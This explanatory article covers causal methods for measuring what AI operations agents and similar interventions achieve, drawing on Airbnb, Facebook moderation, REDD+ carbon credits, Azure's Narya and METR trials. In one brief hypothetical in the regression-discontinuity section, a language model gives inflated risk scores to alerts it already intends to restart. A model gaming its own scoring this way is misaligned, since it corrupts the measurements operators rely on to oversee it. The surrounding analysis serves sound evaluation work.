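Airbnb wanted to measure the effect of a tool that automated part of its operations staff's work, but it could not assign the tool at random and had too few staff for a conventional experiment. Its analysts trained a machine-learning model on data from staff without the tool, then used it to predict how productive the tool's users would have been without it. The estimated effect was the users' actual productivity minus their predicted productivity.

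The analysts checked the model with 100 A/A tests, which compare groups that both lack the tool, so the true effect is zero. The predictions were on average 2% too high, so a real gain of 5% would look like a gain of about 3%. The error was similar in different periods, so the analysts subtracted it. They also used the spread of the 100 results to judge how large an estimate could arise by chance.

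The method gave nearly the same answer as a large randomised experiment when applied to that experiment's data. This shows that the correction worked where the two groups were already alike. It is less reassuring about the tool itself, because managers may have given the tool to faster workers. The A/A tests could not detect this because they included only people without the tool. An operator comparing regions has the same problem if the region with the agent differs in ways the model's features don't capture.

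### What goes wrong with operational agents

The agent must not affect the comparison regions. Suppose it prevents 5 failures per million in region A, partly by moving work to region B, where the extra load causes 4 more. Half of synthetic A comes from B, so synthetic A's failure rate rises by 2 per million and the agent appears to prevent 7. Interference can also hide part of a benefit. If the agent corrects a shared setting and prevents 3 failures per million in every other region, its effect in A appears to be 2 instead of 5.

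An analyst can leave out regions that exchange work with A or use a similar agent. Abadie and colleagues excluded four states that had introduced large tobacco-control programmes and seven that had sharply raised cigarette taxes. But excluding regions reduces the number of placebo tests, and a company with four regions may have no unaffected ones left.

Companies also tend to introduce an agent after a bad period, so regression to the mean makes the agent look effective. Synthetic control does not automatically prevent this. Suppose region A normally has 45 failures per million but had 60 in the month before the launch. An analyst who matches on that month alone will choose regions that always have about 60. When A returns to 45, even a useless agent will appear to have prevented 15 failures per million. Matching over a long period reduces the influence of one bad month.

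Co-interventions, such as new monitoring introduced in the same week as the agent, also contribute to the gap between A and its synthetic version. Pickett and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in studies of Alaska's yearly cash payments to residents, which began in 1982, soon after the state revised its tax code and abolished its income tax. Adding comparison states cannot separate the effects of changes that happened only in Alaska. A company can avoid the problem by delaying the other changes or by making them in the comparison regions at the same time.

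Updates to the agent cause the same problem here as in a long holdout. The analyst can report a separate gap for each version, but a version that runs for two weeks provides little data. The comparison also ends once the other regions get the agent. Abadie and colleagues stopped their analysis in 2000 because many other states were adopting anti-tobacco measures by then.

The weights depend only on data from before the launch, so the analyst can choose and record them before seeing any results. Abadie notes that this prevents anyone from searching for weights that give the result they want.

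### Cases just above and below a threshold

Many agents act when a score passes a fixed threshold. Suppose an agent restarts a service when the service's risk score reaches 80. A service that scores 79.9 is practically the same as one that scores 80.1, but the agent restarts only the second. Regression discontinuity uses the jump in outcomes at the threshold to estimate the effect of acting.

The rule may have exceptions. Engineers might restart 10% of services that score just below 80, and the agent might fail to restart 10% of those just above. The analyst then uses a fuzzy regression discontinuity:

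effect = (jump in the outcome) / (jump in the share that gets the action).

If the share of alerts that clear rises from 70% to 74% at the threshold, and the share that get a restart rises from 10% to 90%, the estimated effect of a restart is 4/0.8 = 5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to alerts that get a restart because their score crossed the threshold and would not have got one otherwise.

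Nothing else may change at the threshold. If a score of 80 also pages an engineer, the jump in outcomes includes the effect of the engineer's work. The scores must also be free of manipulation. A language model that both scores alerts and decides on restarts might give an 80 to every alert it has already judged to need a restart, and the alerts on either side of the threshold would no longer be alike.

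Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this design on Facebook, where a randomised experiment would have meant leaving harmful comments in place. Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to violate the rules on violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, so readers see them only if they choose to show all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them.

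The researchers had data on 412 million comments by adults in the United States over three months in 2022. For each discussion thread and each user, they took the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of a threshold and counted what happened next. They gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold. The design had to be fuzzy because user reports and other systems also affect which comments Facebook removes.

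| Outcome after a deletion | Estimated effect | Average just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.95 (95% confidence interval −1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
| Later comments in the same threads | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 27.7 |
| Violations by first-time offenders within 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.23 |
| Comments and posts by first-time offenders within 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | 13 |

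Violations in the short threads also fell among people other than the deleted comment's author. Among first-time offenders, the drop in violations persisted for 28 days, while the drop in commenting faded. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no significant effect on any outcome.

A "violation" here means a comment that Facebook later hid or deleted, so users who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would also appear to have improved.

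The results apply only to comments near the two thresholds. A blatant threat scores far above the deletion threshold, and the data contain no similar comments that Facebook left visible. Deleting such a comment might help more, or its author might be harder to deter. The study cannot show what would happen if Facebook deleted much milder comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deleting with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

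For an operations agent, the estimate at a score of 80 can help an operator decide whether to move the threshold to 78 or 82. It is weak evidence for the agent's effect on alerts that score 95, which may include most of its valuable work. To estimate the effect on those alerts, the operator needs a holdout among them.

### Forest carbon credits

Synthetic controls have exposed inflated claims about projects that protect tropical forests. These projects, known as REDD+, sell carbon credits to companies that want to offset their emissions. A project's developers forecast how much forest would disappear without the project, and the project earns credits for the difference between that baseline and the actual loss.

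West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, examined 26 projects in six countries. They compared most projects with circular areas of the same size elsewhere in the same country, weighted to match the project's earlier deforestation and features such as slope and distance to towns. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Of 89 million expected credits, they could link only 5.4 million, or 6.1%, to real reductions in emissions. According to Mongabay (2023), 68% of the credits came from projects with no significant reduction.

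Writing for CIFOR, a forestry research organisation, co-author Sven Wunder blamed baselines that extended past trends and that developers had wide freedom to choose among. Many projects were also in remote forests that faced little threat. West et al. (2025) add that the more catastrophic the baseline, the more credits a project can claim.

A company selling an operations agent could do the same thing. Suppose it extends a rising trend to forecast 1,200 incidents next year, the customer has 900, and the company claims to have prevented 300. If a forecast based on similar systems without the agent would have been 920, the agent prevented about 20.

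Verra, which certified the projects, criticised the synthetic controls in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). It objected that analysts can also choose comparison areas to get the answer they want, and that two projects had only one comparison area each. Permian Global Research, another critic, found that the most heavily weighted area for one Colombian project was 900 kilometres away in the Amazon, while the project was in mountain forest near the Pacific.

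Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made the most detailed case. One of them belonged to an advisory group at Verra. They argued that the satellite data missed much of the deforestation. If satellites detect a share d of real losses and wrongly report a share f of standing forest as lost, then

measured reduction = true reduction × (d − f).

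In a study of drier African forests, d was 0.19 and f was 0.08, so a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped only 11% of it. In wet tropical forests, the same project would appear to have stopped about 83%.

Mitchard and colleagues also tested the matches by fitting the weights on the first part of each pre-project period and checking whether the match lasted through the rest. In 24 of 30 cases, the match failed at least one of two tests. One project in dense Congolese rainforest had four comparison areas, three of them mostly savanna. When they removed one step that favoured areas with similar deforestation nearby, the result changed sign for seven projects. One in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its synthetic control to 2,500 hectares more.

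They also reported two calculation errors. Correcting both would raise the share of credits with real benefits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which would still leave more than 90% of the expected credits without support.

Later studies also conclude that the projects claimed too much, though their results are more favourable to the projects. In a 2025 study, Tang and colleagues built synthetic controls for 52 projects. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that took part, reports that about a third of the project units significantly reduced deforestation and that 13.2% of tradable credits were backed by real reductions.

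*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. Deforestation was lower than in the comparison areas for 36 projects, but the difference was statistically significant for only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Excluding the nine projects that issued the most credits lowered the ratio to about 4.

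Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about satellites. A global dataset showed more deforestation inside the projects than the projects' own maps did, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. This was not the dataset Mitchard and colleagues had criticised, and the projects had not published the figures needed to check the areas behind their baselines. But evaluations using either dataset found inflated claims. The researchers attributed most of the excess to forecasting methods and to reference areas that were easier to reach than the projects.

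The projects' defenders also argued that outside researchers overlook local threats to the forest. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested this argument with a sensitivity analysis in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*. The strongest factor they had measured was travel time to the nearest town. An equally strong unmeasured factor would still leave 13 of 23 projects with inflated claims, and one three times as strong would leave 6.

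The evidence is therefore much stronger for the projects as a group than for any one of them. An operator with a single treated region has the same problem as a single project, because another reasonable way of choosing comparison regions could turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm.

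## Outcomes that arrive late or are erased by the intervention

All the methods so far compare outcomes, so they require knowing how each case turned out. A service that is healthy an hour after a restart may fail again next week, and its case looks like a success until then. Waiting longer will reveal that failure. But when an agent moves customers off a server before it breaks, the outage that would have shown the move was needed never happens, however long anyone waits.

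### How long to wait

The outcome window is the time after a decision during which events count as its result. Suppose an agent restarts 100 services with suspected memory leaks and leaves another 100 alone as a holdout. A restart empties the memory, but a leak fills it again over the following days. The operator counts a service as a success if it recovers within an hour and stays healthy until the window ends.

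| | Restarted | Left alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy after an hour | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Still healthy after a week | 70% | 63% | 7 points |

When recovery is measured after a week instead of an hour, the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 70%, and its uplift falls from 20 points to 7. The uplift shrinks because only 78% of recoveries after a restart last the week, compared with 90% of those without one. The one-hour figure is still useful to an operator who needs the service to stay up through a busy evening, but it is misleading as a guide to whether restarts can replace repairs.

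Even a week may be too short. If a restart only postpones a failure from the second day to the ninth, the failure will look prevented at the end of a seven-day window. But a longer window delays the answer and includes more failures unrelated to the restart.

A dashboard that shows the current status of every restarted service has no fixed follow-up window. This morning's restarts have had little time to fail, so an agent looks better whenever its workload is growing, because a larger share of its restarts are recent. Statisticians call these recent cases censored, because observation stopped before a failure could be ruled out.

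### Delayed-feedback models

Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases. A customer may buy something up to a month after clicking an advertisement, so a recent click that hasn't led to a purchase may still do so. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) estimates together whether a customer will ever buy and, if so, how long the purchase will take.

For the restarted services that were healthy after an hour, the event is a repeat failure. Let p be the probability that a service eventually fails again, and let λ be the rate at which those failures arrive, so that the average delay is 1/λ. The likelihood, which measures how well given values of p and λ fit the log, is the product of one factor for each service:

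p × λe<sup>−λd</sup> if it failed again after a delay d,

1 − p + p × e<sup>−λa</sup> if it has reached age a without failing.

The second factor covers both the possibility that the service will never fail again, which has probability 1 − p, and the possibility that it will fail but has not yet. The analyst finds the p and λ that maximize the whole product. In the full model, both p and λ can depend on features of the case.

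In the example, 20 of the 90 services fail again, so p is about 22%. If those failures take two days on average to appear, a service that is still healthy after one day has a 15% chance of failing later. That chance falls to 1.4% after six days. Under this model, an old case is therefore a near-certain success, while the outcome of a new one is still mostly undecided.

Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, developed a faster correction for the bias that comes from treating every undecided case as final. Without any features, and with a known delay rate, it becomes

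p = (failures so far) / Σ(1 − e<sup>−λa</sup>).

The sum replaces the number of services with the number that would have failed again by now if all of them were eventually going to. Suppose 90 services a day pass the one-hour check for a week, and they are now between one and seven days old. About 110 of the 630, or 17.5%, have failed again. The sum is 495.5, and dividing 110 by 495.5 gives the correct rate of 22%.

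The correction depends on knowing the delays, which is hard when most cases are recent. If every service is only an hour old and failures take days, the expected number of failures is roughly proportional to p × λ, so the data can't distinguish a few slow failures from many slower ones. The exponential curve also assumes that repeat failures begin immediately. If a leak needs three days to fill the memory, the quiet first days may wrongly raise the estimated chance that the service is fixed. Safari and colleagues also tested a more flexible curve, but both versions assume that p stays constant, which may not hold if the agent gets a new version every month.

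### What Narya gained by waiting

*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a trade-off between waiting for accurate labels and using fresh data. Microsoft faced the same trade-off with Narya, its service for protecting virtual machines on Azure nodes that are likely to fail.

Levy and colleagues counted interruptions for 10 to 30 days after each decision, depending on the actions. They started from the decision rather than the action so that unrelated reboots between the two counted equally against every plan. The old plan waited seven days before forcing the last virtual machines off a node, so it needed a window of about 10 days. Another plan steered new virtual machines away from a node for 15 days and then returned it to normal use, so they needed the full 30 days to see whether the node failed after its return.

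A bandit algorithm can't shift cases towards the better action until it has results, so long outcome windows slow it down. Levy and colleagues compared three ways of supplying those results.

| When the bandit receives the results | Average reduction in interruptions |
|---|---|
| After the full window | 8.50% |
| Day by day as interruptions occur | 8.45% |
| On the day the action is completed | 7.12% |

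Waiting for the full window achieved about a fifth more than scoring actions immediately. Levy and colleagues had expected daily updates to do best because that method uses more information. They suggest that partial results can mislead when interruptions are spread unevenly over the window. Under the old plan, for example, forced moves happened at the end of the seventh day, so the plan would look better on day three than it was. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and the gap between the full window and daily updates is too small to matter. Daily updates also respond faster when the system changes.

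An experiment on nodes with disk-controller errors took even longer to show a benefit. In past records, 85% of such nodes had failed within seven days, most of them within hours. In July 2019, Microsoft began comparing the old plan with doing nothing. The early results were disappointing because few virtual machines could move in time. Either the node failed too quickly or its disk was already too damaged.

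The difference became significant after a few months. When the experiment ended in December, Levy and colleagues estimated that the old plan had prevented about 28% of the interruptions from this type of failure. The benefit came mostly from blocking new virtual machines. As short-lived machines stopped normally, no new ones replaced them, so a node that failed repeatedly had fewer machines to interrupt.

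Repeated failures take time to appear, and the experiment became more sensitive as it collected more nodes. The published account does not separate these two reasons for the late result. If Microsoft stopped the experiment because the difference had become significant, the 28% figure is probably somewhat too high.

### Using a quick measure in place of a slow one

Most operators can't wait five months for every result, so they use a proxy outcome, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one. Online platforms do this routinely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs.

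Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality signals, such as those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active.

Agreement between early and late results can also hide missed benefits. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would match those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) also examined 200 Netflix tests, using two weeks of data to predict the two-month result. Of the changes predicted to be beneficial, 79% were significantly beneficial at two months, but the predictions identified only 65% of the beneficial changes. The 95% and 65% figures are compatible because most of the tests showed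 no significant effect. If 21 of the 200 changes were beneficial, the predictions would identify about 14, miss 7 and wrongly include about 4 others, so roughly 95% of the decisions would still be right.

Such a prediction is called a surrogate index. The analyst takes old cases with known long-term outcomes Y and fits

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where S is a set of early measures and X is what was recorded before the decision. In a new experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average of μ in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. They could have estimated its effect on average employment over nine years from the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller.

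*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for the method. The new experiment must be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. Comparability requires the relationship between early and late outcomes to be the same in the old cases as in the new ones. Surrogacy requires that, once S and X are known, whether a case was treated gives no further information about Y.

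An agent that clears alerts without fixing faults violates surrogacy. In the example, suppose the old cases are alerts where nobody restarted the service, and the only early measure is whether the service was healthy after an hour. In those cases, 90% of the one-hour recoveries lasted a week. The index predicts long-term success for 0.9 × 90% = 81% of restarted services and 0.9 × 70% = 63% of the others, an uplift of 18 points. The true uplift is 7 points. Recoveries after a restart are less likely to last than recoveries without one, so the restart affects long-term success even among services with the same one-hour result.

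*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail. First, the early and late outcomes can share a hidden cause. Here the leak causes both the alert and the later failure, and the restart removes the alert but not the leak. Second, the intervention can affect the late outcome other than through the early one, as when a restart corrupts a file that the service won't need until Friday.

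In the worst case, the quick measure improves while the slow one gets worse, which is known as the surrogate paradox. If 30 of the restarted services had failed again instead of 20, restarts would have looked 20 points better after an hour and been 3 points worse after a week. This could happen if clearing the alert stopped an engineer from being called to find the leak.

Choosing a policy by its short-term results is riskier than using those results to predict long-term ones. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. But a policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

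The operator can add early measures that are closer to the fault, such as how fast memory use grows after the restart. Following a holdout for the full week also allows a direct test of surrogacy. If surrogacy holds, restarted and untouched services with the same early measures should be equally likely to stay healthy. In the example, 78% of the restarted services stay healthy, compared with 90% of the untouched ones. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, partly because validating surrogates requires one.

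### When prevention removes the evidence

Levy and colleagues describe a node that Azure gave a 70% chance of failing but did nothing to protect. About 31 hours later it crashed and took 17 virtual machines offline. If Azure had moved them off the node in time, the crash would have interrupted nobody, and Azure might have logged the prediction as a false alarm. A model retrained on many such cases would learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

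*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses "naive updating" to mean replacing a risk model with one fitted to data collected while people were acting on the first model's predictions. The first model estimates the risk without intervention. The second estimates the risk when people are already acting on the first model's predictions, but they no longer have those predictions once the second model replaces it. The paper compares this to a country that vaccinates widely against influenza, sees few cases and concludes that it no longer needs the vaccine.

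Suppose 50% of servers with a certain disk warning cause an outage within a month if left alone, and 10% do if an agent intervenes. Every month, the operator retrains the risk model on the previous month's outcomes. One agent intervenes on every server with the warning if the predicted risk is above 20%. Another intervenes on a share of those servers equal to the predicted risk.

| Month | Predicted risk, threshold rule | Outages | Predicted risk, proportional rule | Outages |
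|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 38% | 35% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 35% | 36% |

Under the threshold rule, the agent protects every server one month and none the next, so outages average 30%. Under the proportional rule, predictions and outages both settle near 36%. The model then looks perfectly accurate, even though intervening on every server would reduce outages to 10%.

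Liley and colleagues analysed the general case, in which interventions increase smoothly with predicted risk. There is one balance point, where the prediction equals the outcome that follows it. If raising the prediction by one point there lowers the next outcome by a point or more, the predictions generally end up alternating between two values. Under the proportional rule, the same increase lowers the outcome by only 0.4 points, so the predictions settle at the balance point.

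A better model can also look worse after naive updating. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude score that gave everyone one of two risk levels was wrong by 12.4 percentage points on average. A more flexible model was wrong by only 5.6 points when trained on data without interventions, but by 21.5 points when trained on data from people already treated according to the crude score. An operator who saw only the 12.4-point and 21.5-point errors might reject the better type of model.

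Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it appear correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. Staff give the patient lower priority for treatment, the patient dies, and retraining reinforces the mistake. A repair agent could make the same mistake by giving up on services it wrongly considers beyond saving.

Leaving the treated cases out of the training data does not solve the problem. Suppose half the servers with the disk warning have severe damage and a 90% risk, and the other half have minor damage and a 10% risk. If the agent protects the severely damaged servers, only the others remain in the training data, and their risk is 10%, compared with 50% for all servers with the warning. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a related situation where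 outcomes are visible only for cases a model accepts. They show that retraining on those cases alone can bias the model and undermine earlier guarantees that it will stabilize under repeated retraining.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to keep a small random holdout and train the new model on it. In *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) calculated how large the holdout should be for a score that identifies pregnant women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Women in the holdout would get normal care, but without the score to guide it. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best size as 10,271 women using one method and 13,313 using another. The expected number of cases was almost the same at both sizes, 8,172 and 8,164.

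That is about 3% of the population, but 3% might not be enough for a service with 1,000 alerts a month. Under the simplest assumptions of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a smaller population needs a larger share held out. They argue that a holdout limits the harm from poor predictions to the people in it, whereas a badly updated score affects everyone. This argument applies only if risks change over time, because otherwise the operator can keep the original model.

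Another remedy is to include the action in the model and predict the risk both with and without it. This needs no holdout, but it relies on assumptions about how the action works. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives the example of a patient who takes cholesterol-lowering statins but whose measured risk factors do not improve. If statins work only through those factors, the patient's predicted cardiovascular risk at the next visit is 17.72%, the same as without treatment. If statins also protect in other ways, the predicted risk is 16.59%.

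Modelling the action requires records of what people did as well as what the agent did. If engineers move important customers off suspect servers without recording it, the model will overestimate how safe those servers are. Modelling also requires overlap, meaning that after any given warning the agent sometimes intervened and sometimes did not.

Accuracy is also a poor guide when predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that giving a model its own prediction as an input can greatly improve its accuracy, but that the same model can lead to very different outcomes depending on the rule for acting on its predictions. A model could be highly accurate because it predicts failures and the agent then lets them happen. The operator should therefore choose the action with the best predicted outcome, even if another action's outcome is easier to predict.

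Independent inspection can show whether a fault existed even when the intervention prevented a failure. After Narya withdrew a node, technicians could diagnose its hardware offline. Levy and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the node failed from the suspected fault, or if Narya protected the node's customers and a later diagnosis confirmed the fault. By this measure, 79.49% of predictions were correct. Suppose that, of 100 flagged nodes, 20 fail, 60 are withdrawn in time and prove faulty, and 20 have nothing wrong. Counting only the failures would give a precision of 20% and make the predictor look worse the more outages it helped to prevent. Adding the faults confirmed by inspection raises the precision to 80%.

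Inspection does not require leaving any customer unprotected, but unlike a holdout, it can show only whether a fault existed, not whether the intervention prevented an outage. A faulty disk might have run for another year without interrupting anyone. Technicians who know why a node was withdrawn may also look harder for the suspected fault.

Software faults are harder to inspect because a restart can destroy the evidence. Before restarting a service, the agent can save a copy of its memory. An engineer who doesn't know what the agent suspected can then check a random sample of those copies for leaks.

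## How often estimates without randomisation match experiments

An operator who estimates uplift without randomising usually can't tell how far off the estimate is. Researchers can measure the error when someone has also run an experiment. They set aside the randomised control group, estimate the effect by another method and compare the result with the experiment's. In studies of job training and online advertising, the error was often larger than the effect.

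### Job training

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to twelve months of training, then tried to place them with employers. A random draw decided who got the training. The economist Robert LaLonde used the programme in 1986 to test the standard statistical methods of the time. Among 722 men, training raised average earnings in 1978 by $886. LaLonde then replaced the randomised controls with men from two national surveys. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reprint the results, which include these estimates of the effect of training:

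| Comparison group | No adjustment | Comparing changes since 1975 | Adjusted for all recorded features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | +$886 | +$847 | +$662 |
| First survey | −$15,578 | +$425 | −$1,228 |
| Second survey | −$8,870 | +$1,714 | −$805 |

The two groups of surveyed men had earned an average of $19,000 and $14,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees, so the unadjusted figures mostly measure that gap. Adjusting for age, education, earlier earnings and similar factors removed most of the error but still made the training look harmful. LaLonde also tried narrower groups, such as surveyed men who were not working in March 1976. Across all six survey groups, the fully adjusted estimates ran from −$1,228 to +$1,466, and tests of statistical fit were little help in choosing among them. The experiment's 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820, so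 chance could explain some of the smaller differences between these estimates and the experimental result.

Comparing changes in earnings worked worse for women. With the two full surveys, it gave estimates of about $3,100 and $3,600 for the benefit, compared with $851 in the experiment. Regression to the mean may be one reason, because people often enter training after an unusually bad year.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result by discarding surveyed men who did not resemble the trainees. They used a subset of the trainees whose 1974 earnings they also knew. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, including double machine learning, and found that the choice of method mattered much less once they limited the data to men with comparable counterparts. With the second survey, the estimates centred on the experimental figure of $1,911. With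 the first, the estimates were all negative but too imprecise to rule out the experimental figure of $306.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test by estimating the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which must be zero because the training had not yet begun. The randomised comparison gave an estimate close to zero, but every method gave a large negative estimate with either survey. The good match with the second survey may therefore have been partly luck. Because the test had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, failing it does not prove that the main estimates were wrong, but it gives no reason to trust them.

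An estimate can also be right about the average effect but badly wrong about who benefits. Before Imbens and Xu removed the poorly matched men, one method's average with the second survey was close to the experimental result. But its estimated effects for different trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, and it estimated that training had harmed more than a quarter of them. An operator who used such estimates to choose which services to restart could make many wrong choices even if the average effect was right.

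### Facebook's advertising experiments

In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer made the same kind of comparison for 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ads, and a control group, who could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw an ad. The researchers ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw an ad with those who did not, to imitate an advertiser who had not run an experiment.

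They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, activity on Facebook, earlier responses to the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of whether the person would respond. One method was double machine learning, which Deoxys also uses. The other, propensity score matching, compares people who had a similar estimated chance of seeing an ad. The results are given as lift, the percentage increase in responses among people who saw the ads.

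| Type of response | Median lift in experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

Suppose people who saw an advertiser's campaign made 1,050 purchases. If the true lift is 5%, the ads caused 50 of them. With an estimated lift of 24%, the ads would appear to have caused about 203.

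Most errors were overestimates, but not all. One group of campaigns had raised middle-stage responses by around 56%, but the median estimate from double machine learning was 23%. An advertiser therefore couldn't correct the estimates by dividing them all by the same number. Both methods were closer to the truth than the unadjusted comparison in about four cases out of five, but double machine learning still differed significantly from the experiment in about three-quarters of cases. The research group's earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, first published in 2019, had similar results. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) reports that in half of those experiments the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

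The bias arises because people who spend more time online are more likely both to see an ad and to buy something. Facebook also tends to show ads to people it expects to respond. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook chooses an ad in a new auction each time it has space, but advertising platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction. The researchers had recorded many of the features only once, before the campaign began.

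### How an agent differs from an advertising platform

An operations agent also chooses its cases using signals that predict the outcome. It may restart a service because the error messages suggest a brief fault, the kind most likely to clear without help. In the advertising data, errors tended to be smaller when few people would have responded without the ads. Similarly, an estimate from an agent's logs should be most reliable for faults that almost never clear by themselves, because few recoveries would be wrongly credited to the agent.

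It helps that an operator can log everything the agent reads before acting. The full input may be thousands of words long, so two alerts will rarely match exactly. But Imbens and Xu describe a result by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin that if the recorded inputs include every common cause of the action and the outcome, it is enough to compare cases with the same propensity.

An operator could measure that propensity by giving a saved input to the same version of the agent 50 times without carrying out its choices. If the agent chooses a restart 40 times, the propensity is about 80%. The operator could then compare restarted and untouched alerts with propensities near 80%, because only randomness in the model's output would have determined which ones were restarted. If the agent chooses a restart all 50 times, there are few or no comparable untouched alerts, so the operator can't tell from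 the logs whether restarting helped. The log must also include anything that affected the action after the agent chose it, such as an engineer's veto.

### Asking people whether AI helped

Many teams ask the people who use an AI tool whether it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares such judgements with the results of a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from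 2% to 39%.

The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025 and to developers who already knew their projects well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers and found that AI reduced the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. They warn that the result may not apply to other tools or later periods. Two randomised trials can therefore find opposite effects and both be right about their own settings.

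METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated a 4% time saving among the 47 new recruits, with a confidence interval from 15% less time to 9% more, compared with the 18% saving among returning developers mentioned earlier. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers held back tasks and a growing number refused to take part at all rather than work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

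Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average of 23%. If the developer keeps half of those 40 out of the trial, the measured average will be about 16%. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that the tasks did differ in this way. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit.

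In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study in which nobody had to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't choose tasks that suited the AI. But the 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

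METR's more recent figures come from methods without randomisation. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR is cautious about these answers, partly because of the errors in participants' estimates in its 2025 trial. Its own staff, who knew about those errors, reported smaller gains than any other group.

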